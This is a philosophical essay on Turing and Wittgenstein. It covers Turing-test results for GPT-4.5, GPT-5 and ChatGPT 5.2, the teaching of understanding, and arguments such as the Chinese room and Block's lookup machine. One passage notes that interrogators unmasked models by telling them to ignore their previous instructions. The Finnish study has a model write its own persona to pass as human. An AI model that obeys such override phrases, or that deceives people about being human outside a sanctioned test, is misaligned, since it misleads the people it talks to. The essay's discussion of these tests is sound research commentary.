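A perfect imitation of a human being would win half the time. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of the time, so it must have matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than the actual people did. The interrogators' approach helps explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typing mistake. They did best when they wrote something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried this. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than the kind of intelligence Turing probably had in mind.

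Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games of fifteen minutes instead of five, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. According to UC San Diego, models also passed as human in these longer games.

Another difficulty is that researchers wrote the persona, so some of the credit for the imitation may belong to them. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) avoided this problem by telling ChatGPT 5.2 about the experiment and having it write its own instructions. The instructions it wrote were to play a Finn between 18 and 35 who writes incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids lists. The test took place in Finnish in May 2026, and the games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

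Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, since it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Many judges seem to have made the same assumption. In 23 exchanges they gave colloquial language as their reason for calling a player human, and they were right in only 2. With so few games, though, the overall result is compatible with judges having a true accuracy of about two in three. The software also gave the model the length of the human player's answer, which may have helped it.

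They conclude that the game tests whether a player can pass as a member of a particular social world, rather than a general ability to think. They mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. Their conclusion brings the game closer to Wittgenstein, for whom words have their use within a form of life. But a spy can pass as a member of a group without being one, and the likeness that §360 requires might depend on the things a spy has to fake.

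These results also make Turing's 1952 forecast look too cautious. He said it would take a hundred years, but less than seventy-five years later the Finnish judges did no better than chance, even though they could ask anything for as long as they liked. A larger test with interrogators who know the weaknesses of language models would be a fairer trial of "no questions barred".

### What people say about machines

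Turing's second forecast is harder to check. In an online survey of native English speakers, Livengood and Sytsma asked one group whether a machine could think, another about a computer, and a third about a robot. The shares who said yes were 26.2 per cent (17 of 65), 36.0 per cent (27 of 75) and 48.2 per cent (27 of 56), respectively. Anyone who told these participants that machines think could expect to be contradicted. Turing had referred to educated opinion, but even among people with some college education, only 10 of 29 said that a machine could think. Religion made a larger difference than education. Of the 36 least religious participants, 15 said yes, compared with 2 of the other 29.

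The samples were small, and the survey predates today's chatbots. It is good evidence that the forecast had not come true by the end of the century, but it is not good evidence of what people would say now.

It also shows why neither Turing nor Wittgenstein would have trusted a poll. Everyone in the robot group agreed that robots are machines, yet nearly twice as many people said yes to "robot" as to "machine". The word apparently affected the answer, although the logic of the question stayed the same. Wittgenstein's remark in §360 suggests this may be because "robot" brings to mind something with a head and arms, which is more like a human being than a factory machine is.

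What people say unprompted would be better evidence. Chatbots now display the word "thinking" while they prepare an answer, and few people would object if a colleague said the program was still thinking. In that sense Turing's forecast has come true. But people said the same of slow chess computers, and Wittgenstein noted that we say it of dolls. A child who says her doll is thinking doesn't wonder what it thought about while she was at school. Beran points out that "thinking" is tied to other words, so that whoever thinks also has beliefs and opinions and acts on its own behalf. If users began, in all seriousness, to ask what a chatbot really believed, or to hold it to an opinion it had given the week before, they would be using "thinking" about machines much as they use it about each other.

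## What counts as understanding, and how it is taught

Teachers often have to judge whether somebody understands something, and schools have long had ways of doing so. Turing borrowed one of them in 1950 for his reply to Jefferson, who had demanded a machine that wrote sonnets because of what it felt. Wittgenstein also used examples from teaching, and much of the *Philosophical Investigations* from §143 to §184 concerns a teacher who has to judge whether a pupil has grasped a series of numbers or learned to read.

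### The oral examination

Turing remarks that people often play the imitation game with one player left out, as a *viva voce*, or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion" (p. 446). In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets the candidate to agree that Dickens's Mr Pickwick reminds him of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The candidate replies that the examiner can't be serious, because the phrase means a typical winter's day and not a special one like Christmas.

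The candidate's replies to suggested changes are better evidence of understanding than the sonnet itself, which anyone could copy out. To reject "a spring day", he has to hear that the line would be a syllable short. To reject "a winter's day", he has to know that the line is a compliment, and his reply about Christmas depends on knowing how people normally take an unqualified phrase. A gramophone record of someone reading the poem, with a switch to turn it on, could do none of this. Turing also wanted the answers to be "satisfactory and sustained", so one lucky reply would not be enough.

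This examiner does not have to pick out the human from a pair, so a machine taking the examination would have no reason to pretend to be a person. That makes the examination a better test of understanding than the three-player game, in which interrogators often judged by typing mistakes and other points of style. But candidates can learn the answers to likely questions by heart. Turing's paper is among the most widely reprinted in its field, so a language model that objects to "a winter's day" may have learned the objection from it. An examiner today would need a different poem and some unpublished questions.

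Turing left open whether a successful machine would be conscious. He did not know whether Jefferson would say it was "merely artificially signalling" its answers, but he doubted Jefferson could still call it an easy contrivance. He thought people could find out whether machines do well at such tests without first solving the mysteries of consciousness (p. 447). The examination is therefore evidence of what the candidate can do with the poem, but it does not settle whether the poem moves him.

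In §531 Wittgenstein says that we speak of understanding a sentence when we could replace it with another that says the same, but also when no other sentence would do, any more than one musical theme could replace another. His example of the second use is understanding a poem. Turing's examiner tests for understanding in this second sense by offering one replacement after another, and the candidate explains why each one fails.

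### Understanding as an ability

Many people would reply that good answers are only a sign of understanding, which is itself something in the candidate's mind. Wittgenstein gives this view to an imagined critic in §146, who says that continuing a series correctly is only *applying* one's understanding, a state from which the correct use flows. The critic can point out that we often seem to grasp a thing in a flash, and Wittgenstein examines such a moment in §151.

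One person, A, slowly writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. Another, B, watches and tries to find the law of the series, until he exclaims, "Now I can go on!"

| Place in the series (*n*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*² + *n* − 1 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 19 | 29 | 41 |
| Increase on the number before | | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Various things may have happened to B. He may have been trying out formulas, thought of *n*² + *n* − 1 when A had reached 19, and found that it gave the next number, 29. Or he may have thought of no formula, but watched with a feeling of tension and vague thoughts, then asked himself what the differences were and found 4, 6, 8, 10. He may simply have recognised the series, as most people recognise 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. Or he may have said nothing and written the next number, perhaps with a feeling of "that's easy!", which Wittgenstein likens to the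 quick intake of breath when something slightly startles us.

None of these events is the understanding. The formula might occur to someone who does not understand the series (§152), such as a boy who remembers it from the blackboard but does not know that *n* stands for a number's place in the series. B can also understand the series without the formula, as he does when he works from the differences.

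In §153, Wittgenstein gives two objections to the idea that the real process of understanding is hidden behind all these events. First, even if investigators found something that happened in every case, they would have to explain why *that* was the understanding. Second, B said "Now I understand" because he understood, and he could hardly have done so if his understanding was hidden from him. Anyone who still insists that it is hidden has to explain what to look for.

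The circumstances in which the formula occurs to B justify his saying that he can go on (§§154–155). He has learned algebra and used such formulas before (§179). The boy who remembers the blackboard may have the same formula in mind, but he has no right to say that he can go on. Wittgenstein suggests calling B's exclamation a signal instead of a description of his mental state, and says that we judge whether B used it correctly by what he does next (§180). If B then gets stuck, we may say that he was wrong. But if a loud noise made him lose his train of thought, we may prefer to say that he could have gone on when he spoke but now cannot.

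Wittgenstein also compares how we talk about the duration of different states. A person can be depressed all day, or in continuous pain since yesterday. He can also have understood a word since yesterday, but it would be odd to say he has understood it *continuously*, or to ask when he stopped. Wittgenstein asks whether someone knows how to play chess all the time or only while making a move. If it is only during the move, he remarks, it is strange that knowing chess takes so short a time and a game so much longer. These questions sound foolish because "know" and "understand" are used like "can" (§150). In §199 he says that to understand a language is to be master of a technique, which a person learns and can then use repeatedly, like long division.

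Raleigh criticises one step in this account, Wittgenstein's objection in §149 to calling knowledge of the alphabet a state of the mind. Wittgenstein objects because such a state ought to have two criteria, one of which is how the mental apparatus is built, apart from what it does. Raleigh replies that people correctly called glass fragile and salt soluble long before anyone knew which molecular structures were responsible, so some structure in the brain may likewise enable a child to say the alphabet.

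Raleigh is right about this, but Wittgenstein's main point still holds. What makes glass fragile is a different question from what counts as fragile. If chemists discovered a glass with an unexpected structure that shattered at every tap, it would still be fragile. Similarly, a brain scan could be good evidence that B understands the series, but only because researchers had already compared scans of people who could continue it with scans of people who couldn't.

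Not every kind of understanding is a technique, however. Penco points to a passage in the *Investigations* (Part II, section xi) about judging whether an expression of feeling is genuine. Some people can learn to do this through experience and occasional tips from someone better at it, but not by taking a course. Wittgenstein says that what they acquire is not a technique, and that the rules do not form a system as rules for calculating do. Understanding is still an ability here, because a good judge of feelings can do something that others can't. But nobody can write out the steps, and people may disagree about who has the ability. The sonnet requires both kinds of ability, since there is a technique for scanning a line but hardly one for knowing what will please the person who receives it.

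### The first word a pupil reads

In §157, Wittgenstein asks when a learner begins to understand, if understanding does not arrive in a single event. His example is reading, by which he means only turning written marks into the right sounds, whether or not the reader follows the sense. He imagines people who train others to serve them as *reading-machines*. A trainer shows a pupil a written word, and the pupil makes a sound that happens to be roughly right. A bystander says, "He is reading." The trainer says no, it was an accident. But the pupil keeps getting words right, and after a while the trainer says, "Now he can read!"

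Wittgenstein says it makes no sense to ask whether the pupil was already reading that first word, unless somebody defines "the first word a pupil reads", for instance as the first in a run of fifty correct ones. The trainer isn't missing any information, because he saw everything the pupil did. The change was in the pupil's behaviour, and it shows only over many words.

Wittgenstein contrasts this with an actual device that turns marks into sounds, much as a pianola turns punched holes into notes. An engineer can say that the device began to read when he connected certain parts with wires, and he can name the first word it read. In §158 a critic suggests that people must be like this too, and that if we knew more about the brain we could see when training set up "the reading connexion". Wittgenstein asks how the critic knows this, and suspects that he merely finds this form of explanation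 very convincing.

Raleigh thinks we now have good reason to believe in such mechanisms, since scientists presumably investigate them when they study dyslexia. He adds that we can tell who can read without knowing anything about brains, but this shows at most that our *concept* of reading is independent of any mechanism, and the ability itself may still depend on one.

Researchers can look for the critic's connection directly in artificial neural networks, because they can save a copy of the network at every stage of its training. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a small network that learned the arithmetic of a clock face. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and failed at the others. Much later, it rather suddenly became good at new sums. The mechanism for adding had been forming gradually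 inside the network for a long time before the results improved.

So the critic was right that one can find the connection and that it helps explain the change in behaviour. But finding it does not identify the first sum that the network really added, because the mechanism also formed gradually. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the early traces as the beginnings of addition because they knew what the finished network could do.

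### Turing's unorganised machines and child machine

Turing thought about teaching because he wanted to build a machine that could learn. In his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he argued that human intelligence can realise its potential only with a suitable education, and suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an *unorganised machine*, one whose parts are connected largely at random. The simplest kind he described consists of many identical units, each receiving signals from two others. At every tick of a clock, a unit sends out 0 if both incoming signals were 1, and 1 otherwise. In a second kind, a teacher can alter the connections from outside, through what Turing called interference "mimicking education". He thought such a machine could learn to do any required job, given enough units and enough time.

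Another design starts with an incomplete table of instructions. When the machine reaches a situation the table does not cover, it chooses an action at random and enters it in the table tentatively. A "pleasure" signal makes all the tentative entries permanent, and a "pain" signal cancels them. Turing trained one such machine until its organisation resembled that of the ACE, the electronic computer he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory.

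Turing called the result of such schooling *discipline*. A universal machine, which carries out whatever table of instructions it receives, has discipline in its most extreme form. He thought people could not communicate properly with a machine that lacked discipline, but that discipline was not enough for intelligence. He defined *initiative* only as whatever else intelligence requires. In 1950 he was a little more specific, writing that intelligent behaviour presumably departs from the "completely disciplined behaviour" of computation, but only slightly, so that it does not become random or run in pointless loops (p. 459).

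In his 1950 paper, Turing gave a practical reason for teaching a machine instead of programming it in full. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to fill the storage he thought the imitation game required, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket" (p. 455). So he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This would resemble evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, but should be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

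Turing's definitions of reward and punishment do not mention feelings (p. 457). The builder constructs the machine so that events shortly before a punishment signal become less likely to recur, and events shortly before a reward signal become more likely to recur. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

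He also saw that a teacher can convey very little this way. If the pupil receives only rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches him cannot exceed their number. In Turing's example, a child has to guess the text of "Casabianca", a poem that English schoolchildren learned by heart, and receives a blow for every "no". The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters, including spaces. Picking one character out of 27 (the letters and a space) takes about five yes-or-no questions, so this line alone would take about 165. If half the answers were "no", the child would receive about eighty blows. A child who knew English would receive fewer, since he could guess many of the letters.

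Teachers therefore need other, "unemotional" channels. Turing suggested using rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and then giving most of the instruction in that language. He also considered a machine that starts out with a complete system of logic. If the teacher says, "Do your homework now," the machine records as a fact that the teacher said this. It combines this with another fact it holds, that everything the teacher says is true, and derives the order itself. It is built to act on any order it derives, so it starts its homework.

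### Training before explanation

Turing's shortcut works only once the pupil can follow orders. Wittgenstein was interested in how a pupil learns to do that. In §5 he says that children are taught to talk by training rather than explanation. Explanations consist of words, so they can't teach a child to use words in the first place. Lupacchini connects §5 with Wittgenstein's study of the simplest language-games.

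In §§143–145, Wittgenstein describes an early lesson in which a pupil has to learn to write down the whole numbers. At first the teacher guides his hand through the figures from 0 to 9, but the pupil can learn more only if he goes on to write them by himself. He may write the figures in random order, and then communication stops. He may instead make a systematic mistake and write 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. The teacher can then try to wean him off it, or accept it and teach the usual order as a variation. Wittgenstein adds that there is no sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one. If all goes well, the teacher writes some higher numbers and underlines the figures that recur in the units and the tens. The pupil may then at some point continue the series independently, or he may not. No particular number marks the point at which he has mastered the system.

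The effect of each step in teaching depends on how the pupil reacts. In §208 Wittgenstein describes a teacher who gives examples, lets the pupil imitate them, and influences him by expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. The teacher communicates as much as he knows himself and leaves no further meaning for the pupil to guess. But a smile encourages only a child who responds to smiles. The pupil who adds 2 wrongly after 1000 has had the same lessons as everyone else but reacts to them differently.

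Some words grow directly out of natural reactions. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him exclamations and later sentences, which become a new way of showing pain (§244). Lupacchini quotes Wittgenstein's later remark that the origin and primitive form of the language-game is a reaction, and that language is a refinement of it.

Turing's second design, which has logic built in, is open to the criticism Wittgenstein made of St Augustine in §32. Augustine wrote about learning to speak as if the child had arrived in a foreign country, already able to think and lacking only the local words. A machine that can derive "Do your homework now" from two other statements is in that position, because it already has a language in which "teacher", "says" and "true" have their uses, and its schooling adds to that language. The simpler child machine, which learns to obey through rewards, is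 closer to Wittgenstein's pupil.

On the last page of his paper, Turing suggests giving a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teaching it English as one teaches a child, with things "pointed out and named". This leaves a similar gap, because a learner can misunderstand the pointing. Someone who points to two nuts and says "two" may mean the number, but a learner could take the word as a name for this group of nuts (§28). Wittgenstein accepts that pointing works on children who have learned what to do with the words, as the builder's assistant in his example learns to fetch a slab on hearing "slab" (§6). With different training, the same pointing would produce a different understanding.

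Wittgenstein and Turing both thought that teaching relies on something the pupil does not learn. For Wittgenstein this was shared human reactions, while Turing had the builder supply it by fixing how the machine changes after a reward. Both also thought that a mind needs other people to develop. Turing wrote in 1948 that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power", and that he has to spend about his first twenty years absorbing other people's techniques. They differ more over the pupil's ability to go on alone. Wittgenstein thought that even a basic skill like writing out the numbers includes this ability, since nobody can write them all out for a child to copy. Turing treated initiative as a further ability, which a machine might lack even after it had learned to carry out every order.

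The training of present language models resembles parts of both accounts. Developers start with a network whose connections have random strengths. They feed it an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the strengths slightly to make the actual next piece of text more probable. They then train it on examples of good answers, and reward answers that people or other programs rate highly or that pass an automatic check, which is possible for sums and software. The random start and the rewards are close to Turing's proposals, and his expectation that the teacher would be "largely ignorant" of what goes on inside the pupil (p. 458) also fits. The text serves as an unemotional channel and carries far more information than the rewards do. But Turing imagined lessons, and most of this text was written by people who were not trying to teach anybody to speak. As in Wittgenstein's classroom, correction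 comes before explanation, and the learner goes on to cases that nobody has shown it. The greatest departure from Wittgenstein's account is that the network starts with no natural reactions for a teacher to build on, so it learns the word "pain" from its use among other words rather than as a replacement for a cry.

### A being that needs no lessons

Suppose an engineer built a being that could do everything with words that an educated person can, but had never had a lesson. Turing's argument gives no reason to deny that it would understand. He recommended teaching because it would save work, and if the sixty programmers had finished, their machine could have sat the oral examination like any other candidate. The same question arises in practice when a company trains a language model once and copies the resulting file to thousands of computers, none of which has been through the training.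 It would be strange to say that only the first copy understood English.

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein says that teaching, considered as a drill, causes understanding, but that it is only a hypothesis that we need teaching to produce this effect (p. 12). He finds it conceivable that someone could understand and obey orders without ever having been taught the language, though he admits that this seems "extremely paradoxical". Teaching may also supply a rule that the learner goes on using, as when the learner consults a chart of colours to carry out an order. The rule then matters because the learner uses it now, and the history of how the learner acquired it "drops out of our considerations" (p. 14).

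The American philosopher Donald Davidson took the opposite view in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning it into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, the Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and greets his friends, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson argued that the Swampman could not recognise the friends, because it had never met them, or mean what he meant by "house", because it had not learned the word in surroundings that would give it the right meaning.

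Davidson was right that the Swampman cannot recognise his friends, since one can only recognise somebody one has come across before. It is less clear that meaning and understanding also require a past. If the Swampman gives people directions to the house, explains the word "house" to a child and corrects somebody who calls a shed a house, he seems to have mastered the word's use. He can do this because he has turned up among people who already speak English. Wittgenstein's accidental calculating machine was different, because nobody used its signs for anything. A custom needs a history (§199), but it does not follow that everyone who joins the custom needs a history of his own.

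Raleigh discusses another of Wittgenstein's examples (*Zettel* §608), in which nothing inside a seed corresponds to the plant that will grow from it, so people can predict the plant only from the seed's history. Wittgenstein suggests that thoughts might be related to the brain in this way. Raleigh finds this incredible given modern neuroscience, and there is no reason to believe it of language models, since a copy of a model has the same abilities. Even with such seeds, a gardener could find out which plant he had by letting it grow.

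A learner's history still matters as evidence of understanding. An examiner who hears that a candidate saw the questions beforehand will discount the answers and ask new questions, and the same goes for a model whose training text included the exam. Penco makes the stronger claim that our concepts of thinking and understanding depend on how we learn language, and that machine learning stretches them "near a breaking point". Models need vastly more language to learn from than children do. They also have the literature and science of a civilisation from the start, whereas children begin with perception, emotion and physical contact and take years to reach abstract ideas. And models sort things into patterns that even their programmers cannot grasp the way they grasp ordinary concepts.

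The amount of text a model learns from seems irrelevant to whether it understands. Someone who needed a thousand swimming lessons can swim just as someone who needed ten can. Penco's other two differences matter more, because they may leave the model with a different ability. A child who has learned the word "hot" pulls her hand back from the stove and warns her brother. A model that has learned the word from text can explain burns better than she can, but unless someone connects it to a thermometer or a camera, it can't detect whether a particular stove is hot.

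## Whether using words well is enough for understanding

A model that has learned the word "hot" from text can use it correctly in thousands of sentences. In §43 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein wrote that for a large class of cases, though not for all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. If he is right, it is hard to say what a machine would still lack if it used words as people do. Critics have suggested that it lacks something no specification can capture, a grasp of what the words are about, the right kind of inner processing, or a life in which the words matter.

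### Polanyi and the "Semantic Function"

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, argued with Turing about meaning at Manchester University on 27 October 1949. The notes of that discussion, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, are a rough draft that records only fragments of the argument. Polanyi held that the "Semantic Function" lies outside the formalisable system. By "Semantic Function" he seems to have meant whatever makes signs stand for something. For example, a table of rules can determine which marks to write after "12 × 4", but not whether the marks refer to eggs or miles.

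Turing distinguished the conscious method he uses to do a sum on the blackboard from the neural mechanism that works unconsciously while he does it. Polanyi took him to be suggesting that someone could eventually specify the semantic function too, and objected that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said it would be impossible to find the program inside even quite a simple machine and that we are in the same position with the brain, but it does not follow that the brain has no program.

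Turing was right about that inference, but present language models raise a difficulty that neither man considered. Developers can print out every number in a model, yet they cannot tell from this complete specification what the model is doing. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, remarks that the number 0.42 at one unit of a network means nothing by itself. A complete map of a brain would presumably be no easier to read. If being unable to find meaning in the specification proved that a machine means nothing by its words, it would prove the same about people.

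In his last recorded reply, Polanyi said that "acceptance as a person implies the acceptance of unspecified functions". This concerns how people treat one another rather than what an investigator could find in a mind, and it is close to Wittgenstein's remark about having an attitude towards a soul. But it gives no reason why people could never take that attitude towards a machine.

### The Chinese room

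In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people would say that he did not eat it, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could give the same answer, because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understand stories. The American philosopher John Searle set out to refute this claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

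Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by their shapes. He then receives a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what the story is about.

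Searle argues that he has everything a program could give a computer and still does not understand the symbols, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He says the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", and whatever meaning they seem to have is in the minds of the people who write the program and use its output. He does think a machine can understand, because he regards the brain as a machine that understands through its biological causal powers. He leaves open whether other materials could have the same powers.

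Researchers at Berkeley answered Searle with what he calls the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still would not understand Chinese. To the objection that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle replied that they are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

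Searle assumes that if anything in the room understood Chinese, the man would be aware of it. Wittgenstein had argued that understanding is not something a person finds in himself, such as a formula or a feeling, which suggests another way to describe the case. Suppose the man has memorized the rules, and somebody hands him a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. He follows the rules and writes a grateful reply in excellent Chinese, but he does not leave the building. He cannot tell an English friend what the note was about, or order a hamburger in Chinese when he is hungry. We say that he does not understand Chinese because he cannot do such things, and we need not look for a missing inner ingredient. Penco notes that Klaus Obermeier answered Searle in a similar spirit in 1983, by connecting thinking with understanding as performance.

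Searle would say that this confuses how we know someone understands with what we attribute to him. But Wittgenstein treated being able to go on as a criterion of understanding, so for him that ability is part of what "understanding" means. On his view, we should decide whether the Chinese room understands by looking at what it can do. It can only answer written questions about stories, so even a generous judge would credit it with very little understanding.

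Searle also draws a conclusion about the whole from a fact about one part. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker call a closely related mistake the "mereological fallacy": ascribing to a part of a being, such as its brain, what makes sense only of the whole being. Durt quotes them on this in *From Calculus to Language Game*. But Bennett and Hacker also deny that computers can follow rules, because they hold that only a being that can justify what it does, correct its mistakes and teach others can do so. The Wittgensteinian reply therefore defeats Searle's proof but does not establish that the room, or any computer, understands.

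Durt also complains that Searle takes for granted what Turing was asking. Searle supposes that a rulebook could produce a native speaker's answers, and Durt thinks such a book exists only in fairy tales. Language models have since supplied the rules, because each of their answers results from multiplications and additions that a clerk could do on paper. With LLaMa-3.1-405B, a clerk who did one multiplication a second would need roughly thirteen thousand years for each word or part of a word. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that a man and some bits of paper obviously could not understand anything, though it does not refute Searle. People have that feeling because they picture a far smaller system than the argument requires.

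### The machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone says. He imagined a large team of programmers who list every conversation that is short enough to type in an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might always write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a remark, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

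The machine can say something sensible at every point, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. He allows that intelligent beings can work in different ways, and would count Martians with very different minds as intelligent.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its programmers would have to prepare for every possible conversation. If the interrogator had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, there would be 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, which is several billion for every atom in the Earth. A language model contains a few hundred billion numbers, far too few to hold such a list. If it goes on answering new remarks sensibly, it must be working the answers out somehow. Block says that a machine with general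 methods of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. His argument therefore counts against a language model only where the model is repeating something it has memorised.

The machine can still serve as a counterexample to the definition Block was attacking. To show that he was not changing the meaning of "intelligent", Block describes Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black in one game and white in the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Once we learn this, we stop thinking he is a genius. But we could also have exposed Jones by giving him a single opponent. The example shows that a performance can mislead when we have seen too little of it, and someone who defines intelligence by behaviour can accept that.

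A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, contends that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One difference in its behaviour is that it cannot reply once the hour is up. Block answers that programmers could in principle make a longer list for a longer test, but every such machine would eventually stop replying, and nobody's understanding of English ends after a set number of remarks.

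Wittgenstein offers a reason not to worry much about machines that could not exist. He remarks in §142 that weighing cheese to fix its price would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank suddenly for no obvious reason. Our idea of a price doesn't have to allow for that possibility. Similarly, if complete lists of conversations were common, questioning people would be a poor way to find out whether they understood. But it is a good way in our world, where the word "understand" developed.

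### Bodies, needs and forms of life

The most Wittgensteinian objection starts from Wittgenstein's view that words have their use within a form of life. Language models have no bodies, do not get hungry or hurt, and lose nothing if what they say is false. Penco lists several philosophers who argue along these lines. Hubert Dreyfus argued against artificial intelligence from 1972 on, claiming that nobody can program a form of life. Rom Harré stressed that human skills and practices belong to the human world.

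Turing took the point more seriously than his 1950 game suggests. In his 1948 report he considered building a machine with cameras, microphones and wheels and letting it roam the countryside, but he noted that it would still have no contact with "food, sex, sport" and many other things that interest people. He therefore proposed to begin with a brain without a body and asked what it could learn. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive achievement, since it is the most human, but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. In 1950 he granted that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream might make it harder for the machine and a person to be friends (p. 448).

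An obvious remedy is to give the machine a body. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) describes the relevant test as whether a candidate can do everything that a body with a mind can do, not just converse. Searle had already imagined himself inside a robot with a television camera and mechanical limbs, receiving Chinese symbols from the camera and sending out others that moved the legs, without knowing where any of them came from or went to. He concluded that the robot had no understanding either. This argument has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply. If such a robot pulled its hand off a stove and warned the cook, we would ask whether the robot knew the stove was hot. The ignorance of the person inside wouldn't settle that, just as the fact that no nerve cell knows the stove is hot doesn't settle whether we know it.

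The objection that a model has no body is much stronger for some words than for others. A model doesn't need a body to use "prime number" or "subjunctive", since people learn these words mostly through talk and writing. Its lack of a body matters more for "hot" and "pain". People use "pain" both to talk about other people's pain and to express their own. The few people born unable to feel pain can learn to recognise it in others and give sound advice about it, but they lack the ordinary use of "I am in pain". A model might also have the first use and lack the second. Promising has a different requirement, which is that others can hold the speaker to the promise later.

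Critics therefore go too far if they conclude from a model's lack of a body that it understands no words. Wittgenstein also remarks that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him (Part II, section xi). A talking lion would live differently from us and would presumably use words to suit its life. Language models have even less in common with us than lions do, but we easily follow what they write because they learned their words from us.

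### The dispute over language models

Some linguists deny that models know a language because, for example, they fail to draw the correct tree diagram of a sentence. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, replies that his five-year-old cannot draw one either and is a highly competent speaker. He writes, "What counts is use!" He adds that models do well even at some of the linguists' own exercises. GPT-4 was better than people at judging whether sentences were grammatical by the normative standard, and in an informal test GPT-5 wrote grammatical nonsense as well as adults did.

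Lupyan's argument about tree diagrams is convincing. Wittgenstein also observed that we rarely think of rules while we talk and mostly cannot state them when asked (*Blue Book*, p. 25). But Lupyan also challenges critics who say that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". He asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are all too credulous to tell competent speech from parroting. This is weak evidence, because even a much simpler program can seem to understand. Block recalls that Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, a simple chatbot he had written.

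Lupyan goes on to say that people use language to work out what others think, to communicate goals, and to get others to act in the speaker's interests. That last use requires a speaker who has interests, so one can accept Lupyan's slogan and still doubt that a model uses language in all of these ways.

Gardavski (2022), in *Wittgenstein and LaMDA*, argues that people settle what a word means by using it together and reacting to one another's mistakes, and that models have no real share in this practice. He says a machine instead manipulates symbols by rigid rules laid down in advance. He infers that LaMDA, a Google chatbot that told its testers it was afraid, did not understand its own answers.

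The contrast does not fit language models well. Rigid rules determine the arithmetic inside the model, but nobody gave it a rule for the word "afraid", which it learned from how people had used it. Gardavski also holds that having a feeling means being part of a community's language practice. That would rule out fear in dogs, although Wittgenstein remarks that we do say a dog is afraid his master will beat him (§650). Gardavski's conclusion is more persuasive for LaMDA's particular sentence. A frightened man turns pale, backs away and wants company, and his friends try to reassure him. LaMDA's words continued a pattern from human conversation, but none of these reactions accompanied them.

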